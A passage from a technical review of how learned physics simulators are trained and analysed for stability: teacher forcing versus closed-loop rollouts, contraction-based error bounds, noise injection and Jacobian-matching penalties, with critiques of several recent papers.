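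They then equate an error of 12% with an R² of about 0.35, close to the observed 0.38. But R² measures the error against the spread between runs, not against the size of the state. An R² of 0.35 means an error of about 81% of that spread. An error of 12% of the state's size would match it only if the runs typically differed from their average by about 15% of the state's size. With the corrected error of 0.087, the runs would have to differ by 11%. Their calculation uses neither value for the spread, so the agreement doesn't test the bound.

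### A cleaner comparison in soft tissue

Greifeneder, Fenz and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Deep Learning for Real-Time Simulation of Soft Tissue Dynamics*, changed the training inputs without adding a physics penalty. Their network predicts how brain tissue deforms under a surgical instrument, for a simulator that trains surgeons. The state is the displacement of about 21,700 points on a virtual brain, and each step covers a twentieth of a second. The network receives the instrument's position as a known input at every step.

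The training method, called stochastic teacher forcing, is scheduled sampling over short windows of time steps. Over 45 passes through the data, the probability of feeding the network a true input falls steadily from 1 towards 0, so gradients flow back through more and more of the network's own predictions.

On ten test simulations of 160 steps each, the mean squared error was 1.90 for a purely teacher-forced network and 0.35 for one trained with this method. The average of the largest errors fell from 6.68 to 3.50 millimetres. Greifeneder and colleagues report only rollout errors, so their comparison doesn't show whether one-step accuracy suffered.

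The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a second experiment with the same window size of 5, the error was 0.51 instead of 0.35. Greifeneder and colleagues also used test simulations to choose which version of each network to keep, which makes the reported errors too low. Neither problem is large enough to explain the drop from 1.90, but repeating the experiment with several random starts and separate validation data would give a more reliable figure.

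Window sizes of 4 and 5 worked best, and 6 or more did worse. On the robot, by contrast, networks trained on 32 steps had the lowest long-range error. The optimiser may partly explain the difference. Farenga and Manzoni calculate that for a linear system that amplifies differences, the curvature of the rollout loss at its minimum grows with the square of the rollout's duration T, so the learning rate has to shrink as 1/T² for training to converge there. Greifeneder and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for every window size, and the largest gradients were about twice as big at size 8 as at size 5. Longer windows might have done better with smaller updates.

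Architecture can also change how errors grow, even without closed-loop training. *A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models* (Biswas, 2026) compares five kinds of network trained to predict one step ahead on a double pendulum, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and a two-dimensional turbulent flow. A multilayer perceptron, a recurrent network and a network of convolutions over time predict the next state directly. The other two learn a rate of change and advance the state with a numerical integrator. Biswas used one-step training, the same training procedure and about the same number of parameters for all five so that only the architecture would differ.

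Biswas then measured the Jacobian, the relative one-step error and the growth of small disturbances. The networks with an integrator had smaller one-step errors and amplified disturbances less, and their long rollouts were more stable and accurate. The form of the update mattered more than the number of parameters, so a fair test of training methods has to hold the architecture fixed, as Singh did. All five networks received the true starting state as an extra input at every step, so the ranking may not carry over to simulators that see only their latest prediction.

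### When one-step training should win

Closed-loop training isn't always the better choice, even for long forecasts. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, work out when it helps for stable linear systems with random noise. They compare three ways to forecast the next H states:

- a one-step model fitted with teacher forcing and then rolled out;
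- a one-step model fitted on H-step rollouts, which is closed-loop training;
- a direct model with a separate formula for each of the H future times, which never uses its own predictions.

When the model receives the full state and can represent the true system exactly, the avoidable error of all three approaches shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training steps. Somalwar and colleagues prove that, for large N, teacher forcing has the smallest error, followed by closed-loop training and then the direct model.

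The simplest example is a state of one number that follows xₙ₊₁ = axₙ + noise, with forecasts two steps ahead. Multiplying the avoidable squared error, summed over both steps, by N and dividing by the variance of the noise gives these values:

| Method | Formula | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 1 + 4a² | 2.00 | 4.24 |
| Closed-loop training | (1 + 12a² + 12a⁴)/(1 + 4a²) | 2.38 | 4.39 |
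| Direct model | 2 + 3a² | 2.75 | 4.43 |

The reason is that the state two steps ahead contains the noise of both steps, so fitting to it estimates a less efficiently than fitting to the next state. For normally distributed noise, teacher forcing is the maximum likelihood method, and with enough data no unbiased method is more precise. The direct model has the further disadvantage of estimating a² without using the fact that it is the square of a. In this example, closed-loop training produces 19% more avoidable error than teacher forcing at a = 0.5, but only 3% more at a = 0.9. For systems with several components, the gap need not vanish as the slowest component's a approaches 1.

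The order reverses when the model receives only a noisy, partial measurement of the state but uses it as if it were the full state. Some avoidable error then remains however much training data there is. This error is smallest for the direct model, larger for closed-loop training, and largest for teacher forcing.

In one example, the true system has two state components and both its eigenvalues are 0.9, but the model receives only a noisy measurement of the first component. The hidden component keeps feeding into the first, so the measurement changes slowly from step to step. Teacher forcing therefore fits a single factor of 0.99, which is best for predicting one step but makes the forecast decay far too slowly in a long rollout.

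The proof of the reversed order is short. Closed-loop training picks the one-step model with the lowest H-step loss, so the one-step model that teacher forcing picks can't have a lower one. Direct training selects from a larger set that contains every rolled-out one-step model, so its best H-step loss is at least as low. This reasoning doesn't depend on linearity. It applies to any network that can't represent the true map exactly, provided that data are unlimited and the optimiser finds the best parameters. But it covers only the horizon used in training, so it doesn't predict Singh's finding that a network trained on 8 steps was better at 368.

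Learned simulators usually resemble the second case more than the first. Data from a solver contain little or no random noise, so closed-loop training loses little efficiency. The network is also never exact, and the recorded state may be incomplete. Teacher forcing is more attractive for noisy measurements of a system whose full state is known and whose equations have a simple form. In simulations of a small nonlinear system, Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings as in their theory.

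Better forecasts also didn't always mean better control when the three models were used to design controllers. In one fully observed example, the model trained in closed loop forecast more accurately than the direct model, but its controller improved more slowly as data were added. In a partially observed example, only the direct model's controller kept the system stable.

### Is the stability only a numerical effect?

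Farenga and Manzoni argue that the stability gained from long training rollouts is merely numerical and no evidence that the network matches the true system. Their argument concerns networks that learn the rate of change f̂ and leave the step to a numerical integrator. With Euler's method (explicit Euler), each step is

x̂ₙ₊₁ = x̂ₙ + Δt f̂(x̂ₙ)

In a one-variable system whose true rate of change is λx, with λ negative, each time step multiplies the true state by e^(λΔt). A network that has learned the rate λ̂x multiplies its predicted state by 1 + λ̂Δt. If |1 + λ̂Δt| < 1, the true and predicted states both decay to zero. A longer rollout therefore adds steps with almost no error, which lowers the mean squared error. As the rollout length goes to infinity, the mean squared error goes to zero for every such λ̂, whatever the true λ.

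When λΔt = −0.1, the true factor is 0.905. A learned factor of 0.5 is far too low, yet for a run that starts at 1, its mean squared error falls from 0.26 over 10 steps to 0.032 over 100 and 0.0032 over 1,000. The integrator's stability region, the set of rates for which its factor stays below 1, depends only on the integrator and the step length.

Farenga and Manzoni extend the result to nonlinear systems that settle at a stable equilibrium. If the total squared error of an infinite Euler rollout stays finite from every starting point near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f̂ at the equilibrium must lie in the stability region or on its boundary. They interpret this to mean that long rollouts push the eigenvalues into this region regardless of the true dynamics.

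The mathematics supports the narrower conclusion that long rollouts flatten the loss around its minimum, which can make the minimum hard to find. They don't move the minimum, as Farenga and Manzoni themselves point out. In the linear example, the loss at any finite rollout length is lowest where 1 + λ̂Δt equals e^(λΔt), so that the network's step is exactly right. This flattening is a serious concern for rollouts of thousands of steps, but less so for the 8 steps of the Robotic World Model or the windows of 5 in the soft-tissue study.

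The stability region also looks less arbitrary in terms of the one-step map G. With explicit Euler, the Jacobian of G is the identity matrix plus Δt times the Jacobian of f̂, so the eigenvalues of f̂'s Jacobian lie in the stability region exactly when those of G's Jacobian have magnitude below 1. Near a stable equilibrium, the eigenvalues of the true map F's Jacobian have magnitude at most 1. Training has therefore given G a property that F also has, though G's damping may still be too strong or too weak.

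The integrator distorts the learned rate of change. For λ = −20 and Δt = 0.2, the true factor per step is 0.018, and Euler reproduces it only if the learned rate λ̂ is about −4.9. Reading λ̂ as a physical constant, or running the network with a different step length, will therefore give wrong results. Long rollouts don't cause this distortion, because teacher forcing with the same integrator also gives −4.9.

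Held-out accuracy gives evidence, which the theory can't, that closed-loop training did more than make the networks stable. A network that had only become stable would keep its rollouts bounded without following the recorded motion. Predicting no change is also perfectly stable, but over 368 steps of unseen walking, Singh's longer-trained closed-loop networks had an error 2.8 times smaller than that baseline, so they had learned a good deal about how the robot moves. The theorem on equilibria doesn't apply here, since a trotting robot never comes to rest.

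Accuracy doesn't show that the damping is realistic, though. Training on recorded targets can make a network contract more than the true map does, because it rewards the network for cancelling its own errors. The growth rate in Singh's experiment kept falling as the training windows got longer, down to −1.38 per second, but there is no corresponding figure for the simulator that produced the recording. Running that simulator twice from slightly different states with the same joint commands would give one. If small differences shrink at a similar rate, the networks have learned a real property of the robot. If they shrink more slowly or grow, closed-loop training has added damping that the robot doesn't have.

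## What contraction guarantees

The growth rates that Singh measured are averages along single runs. An error bound needs contraction, which has to hold for every pair of states x and y in a region D:

‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖, with L < 1.

The region, the norm and the factor all belong to the claim.

### The error ceiling

Suppose that D contains both the true trajectory and the rollout, and that the one-step error at the true states never exceeds ε. Unrolling the recursion δₙ₊₁ ≤ Lδₙ + ε, as before, then gives

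δₙ ≤ Lⁿδ₀ + (1 − Lⁿ) ε/(1 − L).

The first term is the error left over from the starting state, and it decays exponentially. The second term never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout is.

We can estimate ε from held-out recordings. The network's accuracy on its own outputs doesn't appear in the bound, because contraction limits how much G can change between a true state and a nearby prediction.

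If G contracts wherever the two trajectories go, the same recursion also bounds the average error, so the closed-loop loss is at most the teacher-forced loss divided by (1 − L)². *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) proves a general continuous-time version. A small enough teacher-forced loss therefore ensures a small closed-loop loss for a contracting network, although at L = 0.9 the closed-loop loss can be 100 times the teacher-forced loss.

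Users often need only one quantity from the final state, such as total oil production. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which replaces large simulated societies of language-model agents with small models of their aggregate behaviour, extends the bound to this case. If the quantity changes by at most L_O times the change in the state, its error is at most L_O ε/(1 − L).

A ceiling can be too high to be useful. For ε = 0.01:

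| L | Ceiling | Bound after 100 steps | Steps to halve an initial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.63 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.95 | 693 |

With L = 0.999, the error bound after 100 steps is almost as large as the bound of 1.0 for a map that doesn't contract at all. If true states typically differ from one another by about 1, a ceiling of 10 on the error allows forecasts much worse than using a randomly chosen past state as the forecast.

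Lowering L from 0.999 to 0.99 would cut the ceiling to a tenth if ε stayed the same, and would still lower it if ε grew less than tenfold. Training to lower L may raise ε. Sankaran and colleagues describe training on rollouts as trading a higher ε for a lower L, and their networks did become less accurate over one step.

### Simulators with outside inputs

Most of the simulators described so far also receive inputs u, such as well rates or joint commands. The contraction condition then has to hold for every input the simulator may receive:

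‖G(x, u) − G(y, u)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

The proof doesn't change, because the true system and the simulator receive the same input at each step. Two runs with different starting states and the same inputs approach each other, though changing inputs can keep both moving. If the inputs are constant and G also maps a closed region into itself, Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 shows that every run in that region converges to one state. A contracting simulator can therefore reproduce lasting motion only if its inputs drive that motion.

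Inputs may also be forecasts. If each differs from the true input by at most η, and G changes by at most B per unit change in input, the error bound rises to (ε + Bη)/(1 − L). Control engineers call this kind of property input-to-state stability.

A control policy chooses commands based on the simulated state, so an error in the state can also cause an error in the command, which can add to the state error at the next step. If the policy has Lipschitz constant P, each step can multiply the error by as much as L + BP. With L = 0.9, B = 1 and P = 0.2, this factor is 1.1. A network that contracts under recorded commands may therefore amplify errors when a policy chooses the commands, although a well-designed policy can instead reduce them.

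### Contraction near the true trajectory

Few networks contract everywhere, but contraction close to the true trajectory can be enough. Take the tube of radius r, which at each step contains all states within r of the true state xₙ. Suppose that G contracts with factor L inside the tube, that the rollout starts inside it, and that ε/(1 − L) ≤ r. Then the rollout never leaves. If δₙ ≤ r, the predicted state is still inside and the recursion applies, so

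δₙ₊₁ ≤ Lr + ε ≤ Lr + (1 − L)r = r.

With L = 0.9, the condition requires the network to contract throughout a tube at least ten times as wide as the one-step error. A wider tube allows a larger error but may include states where G contracts less.

For example, let F(x) = x² and G(x) = x² + ε, and let the true state stay at 0. G has slope zero at 0, the strongest contraction possible. In a tube of radius r, L = 2r, so the condition is ε ≤ r(1 − 2r). For ε = 0.1, a radius of 0.14 satisfies it, and the rollout settles at 0.11. For ε = 0.3, no radius works, and the rollout passes 1 at the tenth step and 26 at the fourteenth.

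In their paper on the second reservoir, Etienam and colleagues prove two tube results for a simulator driven by well rates. Proposition 2.7 assumes that both trajectories stay in a tube where G has Lipschitz constant L. It bounds the error after n steps by a sum of amplified one-step errors plus Lⁿ times the initial error. The bound holds for any L, but it limits the error over arbitrarily many steps only when L is below 1.

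In Proposition 2.3, closed-loop training is assumed to lower the constant from L to L̃ in a tube of radius r. Under this assumption, if the sum computed with L̃ and the average one-step errors stays at or below r for all T steps, it also bounds the average rollout error.

The proposition assumes without proof that closed-loop training lowers the Lipschitz constant L. Etienam and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that closed-loop training supplies "the mechanism, not a guarantee". The training rewards the network for cancelling its own errors, which reduces stretching in the directions of those errors. But L bounds stretching in all directions, so it may not fall.

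The result also has a gap because it uses averages. L̃ applies to a run only while the run is inside the tube, and a small average error doesn't keep every run inside. Suppose 99 runs in 100 make no errors, while the last makes a first-step error of 10r and none afterwards. The average first-step error is 0.1r, so the condition holds for any L̃ below 1. But the last run is now far outside the tube, where the map may expand, and its error can push the average above any bound. Requiring every run to satisfy the condition would repair the proof.

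Etienam and colleagues say that their test errors confirm the tube condition afterwards. Small errors show that the test runs stayed near the reference, but they don't determine L̃. Over a 20-step rollout, a network with L = 1 and a small ε would also stay close.

### Choosing a different norm

A map can bring all trajectories together even if it does not contract in the ordinary norm. The earlier example, which sends (u, v) to (0.5u + v, 0.5v), stretches some differences by a factor of up to 1.21 in one step. If we measure distance as √(u² + 9v²), so that v counts three times as much, each step multiplies any difference by at most 0.69.

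The weighted norm gives a bound on the error, but converting that bound to ordinary distance makes it larger. A one-step error of ordinary size ε can have size 3ε in the weighted norm, so the bound is 3ε/(1 − 0.69), or about 9.8ε. Giving v ten times the weight would lower the contraction factor to 0.55 but raise the bound to 22ε. For comparison, a constant one-step error of size ε can cause a lasting error of at most 4.8ε in this system.

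In general, a weighted norm has the form √(vᵀMv), where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. If these lie between m and m̄, the ceiling in ordinary distance is

√(m̄/m) ε/(1 − L).

The ratio m̄/m is the condition number of M when m and m̄ are its smallest and largest eigenvalues. Aminzare and Sontag (2014) restrict their tutorial on contraction to norms that are the same at every state and time. Lohmiller and Slotine, whose 1998 paper introduced the name contraction analysis, let M vary with the state. If J is the Jacobian of G at x, the condition for a discrete-time map is that

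JᵀM(G(x))J ≤ L²M(x),

which means that every small difference is shorter after the step by at least the factor L, with each length measured in the metric at its own location.

Tsukamoto and colleagues prove that the ceiling above still holds, with m and m̄ now bounding the eigenvalues at all states. Their theorem compares an undisturbed system with a disturbed one. For a simulator, one can treat the rollout as the undisturbed run of G and the true trajectory as a run of G with a disturbance of size eₙ at each step. The proof connects the two states by a path and adds up the small differences along it, so G must contract at every state on the path.

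State-dependent metrics are very general. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains that contraction analysis gives a necessary and sufficient condition for any two solutions to converge exponentially. However, the metric M is difficult to find. For the full Norne state, it would have about 2 × 10¹¹ entries at each state. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, train a network to produce M, but their simulated robots have only 4 to 10 state variables. They also penalise eigenvalues above a set limit, because √(m̄/m) determines how far a difference can grow before it decays.

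Cho and colleagues also show how to estimate a bound on a learned model's error. They record the largest mismatch between the model and reality on each of several held-out trajectories, then take a high quantile of these maxima. With 19 such trajectories, the largest mismatch on a new one has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding the largest of the 19, provided all 20 come from the same source. For a simulator that contracts with a known L, using that largest mismatch as ε bounds its error with the same probability.

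The theorem that Cho and colleagues derive from this idea is much weaker as printed. Its error measure is the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by the number of steps. This ratio tends to zero for any bounded error, so a bound on it doesn't limit the error's size. Dividing by the square root of the number of steps would give the usual root-mean-square error.

### Contraction over several steps

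One can also keep the ordinary norm and require contraction only over k steps. Let Mⱼ be the largest factor by which G stretches a difference over j steps, with M₀ = 1, and suppose that M_k < 1. Each new error passes through at most k − 1 further steps before the k-step block ends, so

δₙ₊ₖ ≤ M_k δₙ + ε(M₀ + M₁ + … + M_{k−1}).

This is the original recursion with a larger error term. If the rollout starts from a true state, its error never exceeds

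ε(M₀ + M₁ + … + M_{k−1})/(1 − M_k).

For the two-component example, the values are:

| Steps k | Factor M_k | Sum of earlier factors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1.06 | 2.21 | none |
| 3 | 0.77 | 3.27 | 14ε |
| 5 | 0.32 | 4.54 | 6.6ε |
| 10 | 0.02 | 5.26 | 5.4ε |

Longer blocks bring the upper bound closer to the 4.8ε that a constant error can cause. They also require more knowledge of the network, because the bound also depends on the intermediate factors. If G contracts only in a tube, the tube must be wide enough to contain the error as it grows within a block.

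### Assessing a trained network

These ceilings apply to a trained network only once someone has established its contraction factor. *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for its simulator to contract, but notes that its experiments didn't measure the factor or the derivative bounds that the condition requires. It adds that training the network to remove noise from data doesn't by itself guarantee contraction.

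A certified bound is an upper limit on L that holds for all inputs in a region. The simplest way to compute one is to multiply the norms of the network's weight matrices, assuming that the functions between the layers have slopes of at most 1. If the product is below 1, the network contracts. But the product can be far larger than L. Suppose one layer doubles the first component and divides the second by ten, and the next divides the first by ten and doubles the second. Each layer has norm 2, so the bound is 4, but together they shrink the difference between any two inputs to at most a fifth of its size.

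This method can never certify contraction for a network that predicts the change in the state, G(x) = x + N(x), if it bounds the two terms separately and adds the bounds. The total is then 1 plus a bound on the Lipschitz constant of N, so it is never below 1. For N(x) = −0.1x, the true factor is 0.9, but the method gives a bound of 1.1.

Sampling, by contrast, can underestimate L, because the largest Jacobian norm among the sampled states is only a lower bound. The calculation should also use the norm rather than the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue), which is only 0.5 in the two-component example.

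To measure contraction, Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, draw 240 pairs of compressed states from held-out data, run the network for 20 steps from both states of each pair, and divide the final distance between them by the initial one. Their monitor, L₂₀, is the 95th percentile of these ratios. A value below 1 means that at least 95% of the sampled pairs ended closer together than they started. Bhand and Joshi point out that this doesn't prove the network contracts, since the other pairs may separate and any single step may still expand distances.

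They used this monitor to study a form of closed-loop training. Their loss includes a consistency term, which penalises the distance between predicted and encoded states up to 20 steps ahead. The table compares networks trained without this term to networks trained with it at a weight of 0.8.

| Data | L₂₀ without the term | L₂₀ with the term | Networks below 1 with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-MNIST (videos of drifting digits) | 4.96 | 1.01 | 4 of 6 |
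| Pendulum | 2.51 | 1.74 | 0 of 3 |
| CartPole (a pole on a moving cart) | 2.96 | 3.17 | 0 of 5 |
| KTH (videos of people moving) | 3.32 | 1.41 | 0 of 3 |

On the digit videos, the consistency term greatly reduced expansion, and the 20-step prediction error fell from 0.365 to 0.177. Bringing L₂₀ below 1 made no visible difference to accuracy. The error was also 0.177 with a weight of 0.2, although none of the three networks had L₂₀ below 1. There is also little evidence that 0.8 is a special weight. Across the three random starts that Bhand and Joshi used at every weight, L₂₀ averaged 1.04 at both 0.2 and 0.8. The lower average for 0.8 in the table comes from three additional starts.

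Even the lowest of the six values, 0.96, would give a weak guarantee. If 0.96 were the true maximum over all pairs, and differences neither grew nor shrank much within the 20 steps, the k-step formula would give a ceiling of about 20ε/0.04, or 500ε.

With a compressed state of 16 numbers, two of the three digit networks were below 1 without any consistency term. With 128 numbers, the average stayed above 1 at every weight tested for that term. Bhand and Joshi suggest that a larger state leaves more directions in which the network can expand.

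They offer several explanations for the results on the other data, including that control tasks require the network to preserve differences that matter for its actions. They also added noise to the state transitions while training on the digit videos. L₂₀ rose roughly in proportion to the noise, and they placed the control tasks on the same line. The line gives about 3.1 for CartPole, close to the measured 3.17, but 2.2 for Pendulum, where they measured 1.74. The explanation about actions doesn't fit the human videos, which involve no actions but still gave values above 1.

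Less expansion also didn't improve planning on the pendulum. Average returns (higher is better) were −713 without the consistency term and −756 with a weight of 0.8, but with only three networks per setting, the difference may be due to chance. An accurate simulator can have a value above 1 in these control tasks, because two poles that start upright at slightly different angles fall away from each other under the same commands, and the simulator has to reproduce that.

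## Methods that make a learned map contract

The consistency term in Bhand and Joshi's networks reduces expansion only indirectly, through predictions up to 20 steps ahead. Developers can also act directly on the one-step map by training it on noisy inputs, penalising its Jacobian, checking its output against the solver's equations, or choosing a network that can't expand differences between inputs.

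In the earlier example with thin training data, every recorded state has y = 0, so teacher forcing leaves a, the learned factor that multiplies y, undetermined. These methods differ in how they can prevent a harmful value, either by pushing a towards zero or by finding the correct value, 0.5.

### Training on noisy inputs

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) brought noise training to learned physics simulators in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*. Their network represents a material as particles and computes each particle's motion from its neighbours. They added random noise to the input states during training so that the data also covered slightly wrong inputs. *Stable by Construction* (2026) traces the general idea, that noise regularises a learned map, to Bishop (1995).

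A short expansion shows what the noise does. Let the noisy input be x + σz, where z is a list of independent standard normal numbers and σ is small. To first order, the output changes by σJ_G z, where J_G is the Jacobian of G at x. Squaring the error and averaging over z removes the terms that are linear in z. If the target stays at F(x), this gives

average of ‖G(x + σz) − F(x)‖² ≈ ‖G(x) − F(x)‖² + σ²‖J_G‖²

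Here ‖J_G‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian (the squared Frobenius norm), which is never less than the square of the largest stretch. The full expansion has one more term of order σ², but it is proportional to the one-step error and so negligible where the network already fits well. If the target moves with the noise, the result is

average of ‖G(x + σz) − F(x + σz)‖² ≈ ‖G(x) − F(x)‖² + σ²‖J_G − J_F‖²

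A fixed target therefore shrinks the network's response to every disturbance, while a moving target makes that response match the true system's. In the thin-data example, the fixed target pushes a toward 0 and the moving target pushes it toward 0.5. Both values prevent the failure, but only a = 0.5 correctly predicts what happens to a real difference in y.

When a network predicts the change in the state, adding noise to the input but keeping the recorded change as the target shifts the implied next state by the noise. The penalty is then σ²‖J_G − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. This favours a = 1, at which the errors in y add up step by step. Subtracting the noise from the target change keeps the target next state fixed.

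How much a fixed target distorts the map depends on the data. For a linear system, the best network keeps a share s²/(s² + σ²) of the true response along a direction in which the recorded states have spread s. This is the attenuation formula that also applies to closed-loop training. With σ = 0.01 it gives:

| Spread of the data along the direction | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
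| Share of the true response that remains | 99.99% | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Weak noise mainly damps the directions in which the recordings hardly vary. The real system often damps those directions too, so the extra damping may do little harm. Training with weak noise doesn't necessarily produce a contracting map, although Janvier and Meunier (2026) conclude in *Unrolled gradients in disguise* that training on noisy samples does. Where F multiplies differences by 1.1, the learned map contracts only if σ exceeds about a third of the data's spread.

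Recent choices of σ vary widely. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) uses σ = 0.0005 on normalised inputs and leaves the targets unchanged. It adds no noise in the first 10% of training, or in the last 20%, when the network can refit the clean data. Etienam and colleagues use much stronger noise for their second reservoir. In half of the training batches, they add noise to each number in the state that the network feeds back. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 or 5% of the number's value, whichever is larger. If the two papers' scales are comparable, the reservoir network's penalty is at least 1,600 times as strong, because the penalty grows with σ².

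Etienam and colleagues also use noise to bound the total variation distance between the distributions of true and predicted states. If noise of size σ is added to both states, the distance is at most the average rollout error divided by 2σ. But the rollout error is the Euclidean norm of a vector with about 300,000 entries. With σ = 0.02, an error of just 0.0001 in each entry gives a bound of about 1.4, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 1.

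Adding noise takes almost no extra computation if the target stays fixed, but recomputing the target requires a solver step from every noisy state. *Distillation of Foundation Models for Time-dependent PDEs* (2026) replaces the solver with a large pretrained network that generates targets for a smaller one. It disturbs the large network's rollout at regular intervals and trains the small network on the segments in between. The small network learns how the large one responds to disturbances, including any mistakes in that response.

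The version with a fixed target takes less computation and can be good enough. In *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) used it to fine-tune small networks that simulate chaotic equations, with σ set to each network's typical one-step error. It worked about as well as their own method, which needs the solver's derivatives. Shrinking the Jacobian could have harmed these networks, since they should amplify differences, but noise this weak barely changes their response in directions where the data vary a lot.

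### Shrinking the Jacobian or matching it

Developers can also add λ‖J_G‖² to the loss, where λ is a weight they choose. Computing the whole Jacobian would take one derivative calculation for each number in the state, but Hutchinson's estimator needs only one in total. It draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and uses ‖J_G v‖², whose average is ‖J_G‖².

A uniform penalty also weakens responses that the real system has. Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, therefore let its strength vary across the grid. In their method, JAWS, a small auxiliary network outputs two tolerances at each grid point, t₁ for the prediction error e and t₂ for the size j of the local Jacobian. The loss there is

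e²/(2t₁) + j²/(2t₂) + ½ ln t₁ + ½ ln t₂

Nie and Suzuki intend t₂ to rise near shocks, where the state changes abruptly, and to fall in smooth regions. The best value of t₂ is j², which turns the Jacobian penalty into ln j plus a constant. Halving j then lowers the loss by the same amount whether j was 10 or 0.1, so this penalises large Jacobians less heavily than an ordinary squared penalty would. The error term becomes ln e in the same way. Both logarithms can fall without limit, so a constant map (j = 0) minimises this loss alone as well as a perfect one (e = 0) does. JAWS also includes the ordinary squared errors of a short rollout, which are lower for the accurate map.

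With 5-step rollouts, JAWS matched the long-run accuracy of ordinary training on 10-step rollouts, which need more memory. But Bangera and Gupta report that the one-step error rose from 0.009 to 0.036 on a test outside the training distribution.

Janvier and Meunier explain why JAWS still needs rollouts by expanding the closed-loop loss. They consider networks that learn a rate of change f̂ in place of the true rate f. After two Euler steps of length Δt from the same recorded state, the rollout error is approximately

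2Δt (f − f̂) + Δt² [(J_f − J_f̂) f + J_f̂ (f − f̂)]

The first term is the ordinary error in the rate. The first part in the brackets is the mismatch between the Jacobians along the state's direction of motion, and the second is the learned Jacobian applied to the error already made. A contraction penalty reduces only the second part. A two-step rollout loss includes both parts, which are absent from teacher forcing on the rate.

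This account doesn't specify which Jacobian the penalty shrinks. JAWS penalises the Jacobian of the full step, J_G, which pulls G towards a constant map. Janvier and Meunier penalise J_f̂ instead, so their experiments don't test JAWS itself. With Euler's method, J_G = I + Δt J_f̂, so their penalty pulls J_G towards the identity and removes real damping as well as false growth.

They compared this penalty with two others that match derivatives. One penalises (J_f − J_f̂) f, and the other penalises the full difference between the true and learned accelerations. On a spinning rigid body, they trained on 5-step rollouts and tested over 8,000 steps. The shrinking penalty did worst, while matching accelerations beat even a network trained on longer rollouts. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with 2-step training and 640-step tests, shrinking helped but matching helped more. Each result comes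 from a single network. All the penalties needed less computation than training on 10-step rollouts.

One version estimates the acceleration from three consecutive recorded states, so it needs no solver derivatives, and it gave the best result on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. This penalty measures how fast the error in the learned rate changes from one recorded state to the next. It discourages erratic errors but contains no information about states away from the recorded ones. In the thin-data example, all recorded motion is along the line y = 0, so the penalty is the same for every value of a.

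To choose a direction that matters for the rollout, Bangera and Gupta run the network from a true state, take the direction ê of its rollout error, and penalise ‖(J_G − J_F)ê‖². In the example, the first error points along y, so the penalty is (a − 0.5)² and training finds the correct value, a = 0.5. A random direction would be much less efficient in a large state, because with 256 numbers it captures on average only 1/256 of the squared mismatch along any one direction. In the experiments, the error direction did better than random ones for 28 of 35 networks with the same amount of computation.

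They also worked out when matching can help. Using the solver's Jacobian, they calculated what the rollout error would be if the true dynamics carried the network's one-step errors forward. The amplification ratio is the actual rollout error divided by this figure. If fine-tuning removes all excess amplification but multiplies the one-step errors by c, the rollout error is multiplied by c divided by the ratio. With c = 1.2, the rollout error falls to 30% of its old value at a ratio of 4, but rises by 9% at a ratio of 1.1.

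Measurements on 21 combinations of equation, architecture and size agree with this. The errors were measured after one Lyapunov time, the time in which a small difference grows by a factor of e. Matching reduced the error by more than 10% for only 1 of the 34 networks with a ratio of at most 1.25, but for all 20 with a ratio of at least 4. In the second group, the error fell on average by a factor of 8 for the smaller networks and 55 for the larger ones. A growing rollout error alone is therefore a poor reason to penalise the Jacobian, because the system may be causing the growth.

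In *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026) match selected rows of the Jacobian, using solvers that can supply many derivatives. Each row contains the derivatives of one output with respect to every input. On a 64 × 64 grid, the full matrix for a single field has 16.8 million entries. Sampling 256 of its 4,096 rows reduces this to about a million per update, and new samples gradually cover the rest. In their tests, most of the benefit came from sparse or moderate sampling. The solver derivatives still take time to compute, either by automatic differentiation or with an adjoint calculation, which works backwards from chosen outputs.

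Behroozi and colleagues trained a one-step Fourier network on the first 12.5 seconds of a two-dimensional turbulent flow and ran it for 25 seconds. Matching lowered its final relative error from 0.276 to 0.086 and also improved networks of two other types. Each network had 1,000 training samples, but computing time was not equal. The extra derivatives can also improve one-step accuracy, so the final error doesn't show how much of the gain came from weaker amplification. Matching makes a network contract only where the solver contracts, which helps when the aim is an accurate simulator.

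### Contraction from the solver's equations

An implicit solver finds the next state y by solving a system of equations R(y, x) = 0, where x is the present state. For any other y, the residual R(y, x) measures how far y is from satisfying the equations. A physics penalty adds λ‖R(G(x), x)‖² to the loss, where G is the learned map. Computing the penalty requires evaluating the equations but not solving them, so the computation grows linearly with the number of grid cells. Etienam and colleagues use λ = 10⁻⁶ and compute the penalty in one of every seven passes through the data.

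If the residual is zero throughout a region and the equations have only one solution, then G equals F there. The network then has the same contraction factor as the solver. A small residual isn't enough, however. Take a state of one number and the equation 1.25y − x = 0, whose solution is F(x) = 0.8x. If the network leaves a residual r(x), then

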